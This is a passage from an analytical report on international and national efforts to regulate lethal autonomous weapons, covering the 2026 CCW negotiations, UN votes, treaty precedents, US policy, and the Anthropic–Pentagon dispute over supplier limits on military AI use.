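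Basim Razzo's case shows how much redress can depend on a record. In 2015, a coalition air strike on his home in Mosul, Iraq, killed his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition had posted a video of the strike online, describing it as an attack on an Islamic State car-bomb factory, and Razzo found it. American officers offered him $15,000, which he refused. In 2020, after it emerged that a Dutch aircraft had dropped the bombs, the Netherlands reportedly paid him about €1 million without accepting legal liability.

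A scheme that compensated families for every civilian an autonomous weapon killed by mistake would need far less evidence than a trial. The families would have to show that a person died, that the person was a civilian and whose munition it was. Nobody would have to explain the classifier or disclose the threshold, so most of the secrecy objection would no longer apply. The scheme would also cover deaths caused by a hidden fault for which nobody was to blame. But the state would have to admit that the munition was its own, and by late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the missiles that hit the school in Minab.

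## Who sets the limits: treaties, national policy and suppliers' contracts

A government can create such a compensation scheme by law or order, and a later government can abolish it. A treaty is harder to undo, but many governments have to agree on it first. In 2026 an American AI company tried a third way to set limits, by refusing to let the Pentagon use its software in fully autonomous weapons.

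### Two tiers

Most treaty proposals follow the expert group's two tiers, banning some autonomous weapons and setting conditions for using the rest. Under the ICRC's version, an air force could keep the radar-hunting munitions if it limited their targets, area and time of operation. It would have to give up versions that use cameras to look for soldiers, and any version whose effects nobody could adequately predict.

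States used a similar structure in 1995, when they added a protocol on lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, and requires armies that use other lasers, such as rangefinders, to take all feasible precautions against causing permanent blindness. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), 111 states have joined the protocol.

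According to the United Nations transcript, Spain's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that many delegations had wanted two tiers from the beginning and that all had eventually welcomed the idea. But delegations that agree on two tiers can still disagree about what belongs in the first. The least demanding version would ban only weapons that nobody could ever use lawfully, which armies are already forbidden to use. The ICRC's version would also ban weapons that some armies want.

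### How the September elements came about

Consensus under the convention means that no party objects, so any of the 128 parties can block a decision. This favours governments that are content with no agreement, because they can simply wait while states that want new rules have to persuade every other party not to object. As the deadline approaches, the majority has to choose between accepting a weaker text and having none.

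In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The parties hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, but it took until the last night of the last session. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the group had met formally for 30 days over three years. From the second session of 2024 it worked on a draft that he revised after each round.

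In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states had taken that position, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports. But their support could not stop the few governments that wanted a weaker text from weakening it. On 4 September the chair suspended the formal session and stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The group finished in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch.

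The ICRC's delegate told the preparatory meeting that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had received broad support for three years but was missing from the final text. Brazil's delegate said that the text also failed to recognise an existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The reference to anticipating such effects therefore seems to have been removed from paragraph 32 before the group adopted it.

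Turkey made the most detailed reservation on the record. Besides giving its readings of individual paragraphs, it told the group that the work should "neither serve as a step towards nor constitute the basis for" a binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript. It accepted the text only as a technical reference. Ireland described the elements as an agreed minimum on which to build a new protocol, and Colombia wanted negotiators to use the chair's statement on the characterisation as well. Governments could reach consensus on the elements partly because they did not have to agree on how the elements would be used.

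France, Ireland and the United States did agree that the group had left open the question of the legal review of weapons after modification.

### What governments wanted next

The positions below come mainly from the transcript of the preparatory meeting, held a week after the group adopted its report. Russia wanted a new mandate under which the group would remain a forum for discussions, and said that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. The United States asked for several years, more sessions and smaller legal and technical subgroups. It also suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons. According to 日本時事新聞, it argued in a working paper on 4 November that a non-binding document would be best, because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States also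 said nobody had shown that new legal limits were necessary.

India wanted the group to keep deliberating "in a structured and systematic manner". It warned against stigmatising new technology and creating parallel sets of rules, and noted that states face different security conditions.

China's position is less clear. It told the meeting that it supported the continuous development of rules and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. It abstained in October when the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for negotiations. A month later, *The Guardian* listed it among countries that supported a new protocol or were prepared to, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*. These positions are compatible, since China can favour a protocol in principle while keeping its own definition, which would make hardly any existing weapon illegal.

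European states disagreed about the mandate. Austria and Ireland wanted a new protocol. Norway and Switzerland also wanted binding rules but were open to adding guidelines or political commitments. France said the mandate could be a negotiating one, but that it would work towards whatever could win consensus. The United Kingdom asked only for a mandate that built on the report. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises *The Guardian*, reports that fifty states, including France, Germany and Italy, called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate, and that the United Kingdom did not join them. Antena 3's later summary of the same newspaper puts France and Germany among the opponents of binding law, which is difficult to reconcile with the October call. The most likely explanation is France's attempt at a compromise, which Head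 Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* describes as a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions.

Brazil rejected any further mandate limited to discussion. Panama suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if it was going to repeat itself. The ICRC's delegate stressed that the old mandate was over and argued that states should settle the open questions in negotiations instead of using them as a reason for delay.

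The campaign groups Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) also called for a protocol with both tiers, and asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate it.

Singapore made the most thoughtful case for waiting. It shared the hope for binding rules and said many would consider a treaty the gold standard, but it warned that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states that build and use the weapons stayed out. This is a reason to try hard to keep those states in the talks, but it becomes a weaker reason for delay each time they decline to say what would make a treaty mature enough to join.

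### Five days in November

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia immediately objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil-society groups, so delegations had to talk informally, according to Head Topics. They never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Antena 3 reports that on the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the president over the exclusion of states that are not parties.

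Governments had brought very different plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. The United States proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version of a non-binding document by the end of 2029. A third proposal, in a conference document, gave negotiators two years to draft a protocol. The details are in 日本時事新聞, and the last column adds up the meeting days.

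| Plan | What the group would produce | When | Meeting days until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 30 |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 |
| Proposal in the conference document | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 30 |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature is open | Report in 2028 | 20 |

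*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the majority's plan was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of what he describes happened behind closed doors. By his account, a clear majority backed the two-year plan early in the week. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and somebody had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". Friday's draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain. Overnight, this became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and the presumption was then removed.

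At about two in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, the text still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The conference ended shortly before five.

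The expert group now has two years to draw up an instrument by consensus. The group must specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons, consider whether the law needs codifying or developing, and recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. It will meet for ten days a year, first from 1 to 5 March 2027, and report to the parties in 2028. The conference also endorsed the September elements.

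This is a real step beyond the previous mandate, which asked only for the elements of an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, said the parties would decide at the end whether the text was binding, non-binding or a mixture. In the same article, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the process would need intensive negotiation, even though the mandate does not use that word. She is surely right that diplomats will spend the 20 days negotiating, and in that sense the omission matters little.

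The missing reference to prohibitions may matter more. Thöni told reporters that the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak. But if Løvold's account is right, Russia had just got those terms removed, so its delegates can argue in March that the mandate does not require any ban. A single state could then block a protocol at either of two stages, because the group must agree unanimously to recommend one and the parties must agree unanimously to adopt it.

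Anews reports that Nakamitsu called the decision a "significant achievement" while admitting that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia obstructed deliberately while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept. The decision partly supports the diplomats' account, since the United States had asked for a non-binding document and a five-year period and got neither.

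### Votes in New York

The United Nations General Assembly decides by majority, so it gives a better picture of what governments want.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Disarmament committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The resolutions have become more demanding. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) asked the convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 draft called on them to proceed to negotiations, and kept almost all of its support. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus cast the five votes against. The United States had voted for the first two resolutions and switched to voting against in 2025.

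A government risks little by voting for a resolution, because the assembly cannot order the convention's parties to do anything. Some of the 163 governments that voted in favour would probably hesitate over a treaty that banned a weapon they were about to buy. Even so, very few governments oppose negotiating, though they include two of the largest military powers.

### Ways around the veto

One route is Article 8 of the convention, under which the UN has to call a conference open to all states if a majority of the parties agree to a proposal for a new protocol. A majority is 65 of the 128 parties. According to Stop Killer Robots, 66 had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Panama told the preparatory meeting that the option was worth exploring.

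The margin is narrower than it looks, because a state that is ready to negotiate may not be ready to do so over Russian and American objections. South Africa, for example, wants a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks outside the convention. Under the article, such a conference must also adopt protocols in the same manner as the convention, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could therefore attend and claim a veto there as well.

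The General Assembly offers another route to a treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. Supporters took the finished text to the assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia and India abstained and have not joined. China also abstained but joined in 2020, so a state that abstains may still join later.

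Supporters of a treaty could also leave the UN's forums, as they did over landmines. In May 1996 the convention's parties agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. That October Canada invited governments to Ottawa and challenged them to return within about a year to sign a ban. Negotiators could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote if necessary, so no single state could block it. When the United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, the others refused and went ahead without it. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

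The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, followed the same pattern. States at the convention's 2006 review conference failed to agree on negotiations, and Norway started a separate process that produced a treaty in 15 months. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch used that figure in November 2026 to criticise the American plan for a five-year mandate.

| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
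|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | December 1997 | December 2008 |
| Parties now | About 160 | About 110 |
| Stayed out | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, both Koreas | The same, and Brazil, Turkey, Poland and Ukraine |
| Have left | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland | Lithuania |

The mine treaty achieved a good deal without the great powers. Its members destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the United States stopped making anti-personnel mines in the 1990s although it never joined. The cluster-munitions treaty has had less influence on countries outside it. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's.

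Five states left the mine treaty after fears of a Russian invasion, which shows that such treaties are weak when members feel threatened. Ukraine could not leave, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to ban in this way. Armies gave up mines that were old and of limited use, but they expect autonomous weapons to become more important. There would also often be no stockpile to destroy, because drones that target people and drones that target vehicles may differ only in their software. A treaty among willing states would at least commit its members and might deter companies in those countries from making the banned kinds, but it is unlikely to change what Russia does in Ukraine.

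Consensus can still produce new law. In 2003 the convention's parties adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, which Antena 3 overlooks when it reports that they have adopted no new weapons law in 30 years. Norway cited the protocol as a model for the coming talks because governments and technical experts worked on it together. The United States, Russia, China and India all joined it. However, it mostly deals with cleaning up after a war and did not require any country to give up a weapon.

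### Is existing law enough?

Humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, as Russia and the United States argue, and nobody in Geneva disputes this. But governments disagree about what the law requires. In September, Israel and Austria could not agree whether it already requires attackers to be able to anticipate a weapon's effects, which commanders planning strikes now need to know.

This is a good argument for clarifying the law, but less clearly an argument for a treaty. A text that 128 governments have to accept tends to leave their disagreements unresolved in vague wording, as the September elements did. The mandate's supporters in Washington could fairly say that a detailed non-binding guide would help the commander more than a vague protocol. A treaty among fewer states could be detailed and binding, but it would bind only those states.

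A ban on weapons that target people, however, would forbid some attacks that are now lawful. Opponents who say existing law is enough are therefore saying that these weapons should stay legal in some circumstances, and they need to argue for that separately.

### Rivals and inspectors

Some governments fear that a treaty would restrict them but not their enemies. The mine treaty shows that this fear is realistic and can lead states to abandon a ban. 日本時事新聞 raises the same concern about Japan, whose neighbours Russia and North Korea voted against negotiations in October. A protocol would bind Japan if it joined, but would not limit Russian or North Korean weapons.

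How much a country loses by accepting limits that an enemy might ignore depends on the rule. Limits on area and time, or a duty to keep records, would take away little that its army needs. A ban on autonomous weapons that hunt infantry would take away more, especially from a small army facing a large one. But the rules under discussion would leave automatic missile defences legal, and an army could lawfully use those against an enemy's banned drones. Negotiators could also add a clause that lets a state suspend its obligations if an opponent breaks the rule, although that would weaken the rule in the wars where it was most needed.

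The other common objection is that nobody could verify compliance. The laser protocol, however, has no inspectors, and the mine treaty relies mostly on annual reports by its members and on campaigners who check them. Both are humanitarian rules that states accepted largely for their own reasons. Arms-control treaties between rivals have usually needed more verification, and tight limits on autonomous weapons would be closer to those treaties.

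### What one government can undo

The United States would rather each state set its own limits. National rules can be more precise than anything 128 governments would sign, and officials can change them within weeks. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has more detailed testing requirements than any draft in Geneva.

But a government can reverse its own policy as quickly as it made it. US landmine policy changed three times in eight years, although neither the mines nor the law did. Barack Obama restricted anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that ordered a new version of the directive, also rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Another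 president could rescind NSPM-11 in the same way.

States can also leave treaties, as Finland and Poland did with the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but a state leaving that treaty must give six months' notice and explain its reasons to the other parties.

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for a US Autonomous Warfare Command, an institution that would be harder to reverse than a policy. The headquarters, under a four-star officer, would bring together the armed services' separate drone programmes. Its approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare and to help build cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers, according to a memo that Vincent obtained. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

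Congress must authorise a new unified command, and the planners are due to consult it by the end of December on giving the command powers like those of an armed service. If Congress passes no legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. Much of what the command buys will be remotely piloted or otherwise under an operator's direction, so creating it does not mean the Pentagon has decided to remove people from targeting. But the command is supposed to begin operating in October 2027, about a year before the Geneva group reports. By the time the group reports, the command's staff will have budgets, careers and suppliers that depend on these weapons, and American negotiators will have more to protect.

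### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers have some say over the software that armed forces use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was for a time the only company whose models the Pentagon had approved for classified work, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Its terms prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts, and in late February he gave Anthropic a few days to accept.

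Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on 26 February. His objection to autonomous weapons was practical. He wrote that partly autonomous weapons were vital and that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he considered today's leading AI models "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He added that such weapons could not exercise the judgement of trained troops and needed safeguards that did not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, but he said the department had not accepted.

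The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied publicly that it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement or for mass surveillance, which he noted was illegal. He said the department wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions.

Neither side appears to have wanted Claude to run a fully autonomous weapon in 2026, but they disagreed about who could rule it out. "Lawful" is a loose limit because no American statute bans fully autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 permits them after review. If the department had accepted Anthropic's terms, it would have needed the company's consent to change its mind, whereas under its own terms it needed only to follow its own rules, which it could rewrite.

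Each side had a good point about knowledge. Anthropic knows better than any general how its models fail, and a language model trained on text can receive such an enormous range of inputs that a false-match rate is very hard to establish. But the company does not know the mission, the enemy or what happens if the military doesn't have the weapon. The department also argued, on constitutional grounds, that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. That argument supports the government's right to decide what its forces do more than it supports compelling a particular company to help, since a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can ordinarily buy from someone else.

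On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which bars it from defence contracts. Officials had previously reserved such measures mainly for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March because she thought the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under procurement law while it considered the case. It thought that interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war would be more serious than financial harm to one company.

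Neither decision was a final judgment. The judges were considering free speech and procurement powers, and did not address the underlying questions of whether a supplier may limit the use of its software in weapons and whether Claude was reliable enough. In June, The Next Web still described the feud as ongoing.

### What the replacement contracts say

OpenAI, a rival company, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The part OpenAI published allows all lawful uses and bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This forbids only what another rule already forbids, and the 2023 directive, which the contract cites, does not require a person to control each strike.

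OpenAI argued that it had kept stronger protection in practice because its models would run only in data centres, not on the weapons themselves, and its own engineers would be involved. It also said that the contract fixed the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later, weaker directive would not loosen the contract's limits. Outsiders cannot easily check this without the whole document. Only OpenAI could enforce the limits, and to do so it would have to notice a breach on a classified network and be willing to take its customer to court.

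In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House. With eight suppliers, it can do without one. Anthropic's refusal kept its own models out of such weapons but could not keep out other companies' models. A limit of this kind would hold generally only if most of the leading suppliers insisted on it.

Even then, it would not cover many weapons. Radar-hunting weapons need only a receiver and a library of signals, and engineers can build on public models to train the compact software that small drones use to recognise vehicles. A large language model is more likely to be used in a headquarters to summarise intelligence or propose targets. The limits on autonomous weapons in either company's contract might not apply there, because an officer formally approves each strike.

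### The ban on switching systems off

NSPM-11 deals with what suppliers do after delivery. The White House summary says that agencies must ensure that nobody "can disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval. The Next Web reads this as stopping a company from withdrawing a model even over safety concerns about how the military is using it.

The summary addresses government departments, so the rule presumably applies to companies through their contracts and through technical measures, such as running the model on the government's own computers. It does not appear to stop a company from refusing to sell or letting a contract run out. A company with doubts therefore has a strong reason to raise them before it signs.

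The military case for the rule is sound but incomplete. A crew cannot depend on an air defence system that its manufacturer might switch off mid-raid over a policy disagreement. Unannounced changes, even well-meant ones, would also undermine earlier test results. Under the same memorandum, agencies must make sure that their systems are robust and controllable, which they can hardly do if somebody else can alter them at will.

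But the word "modify" covers repairs as well as sabotage. Suppose a company discovers that its software for camera-guided munitions mistakes school buses for military trucks. Under the rule, it can warn the Pentagon and offer a corrected version, but it may not install it or suspend the software until officials agree. A slow approval would leave the munitions in use with a known fault, as the Patriot battery at Dhahran was. The rule therefore needs a quick procedure for urgent safety repairs, but the public summary does not mention one.
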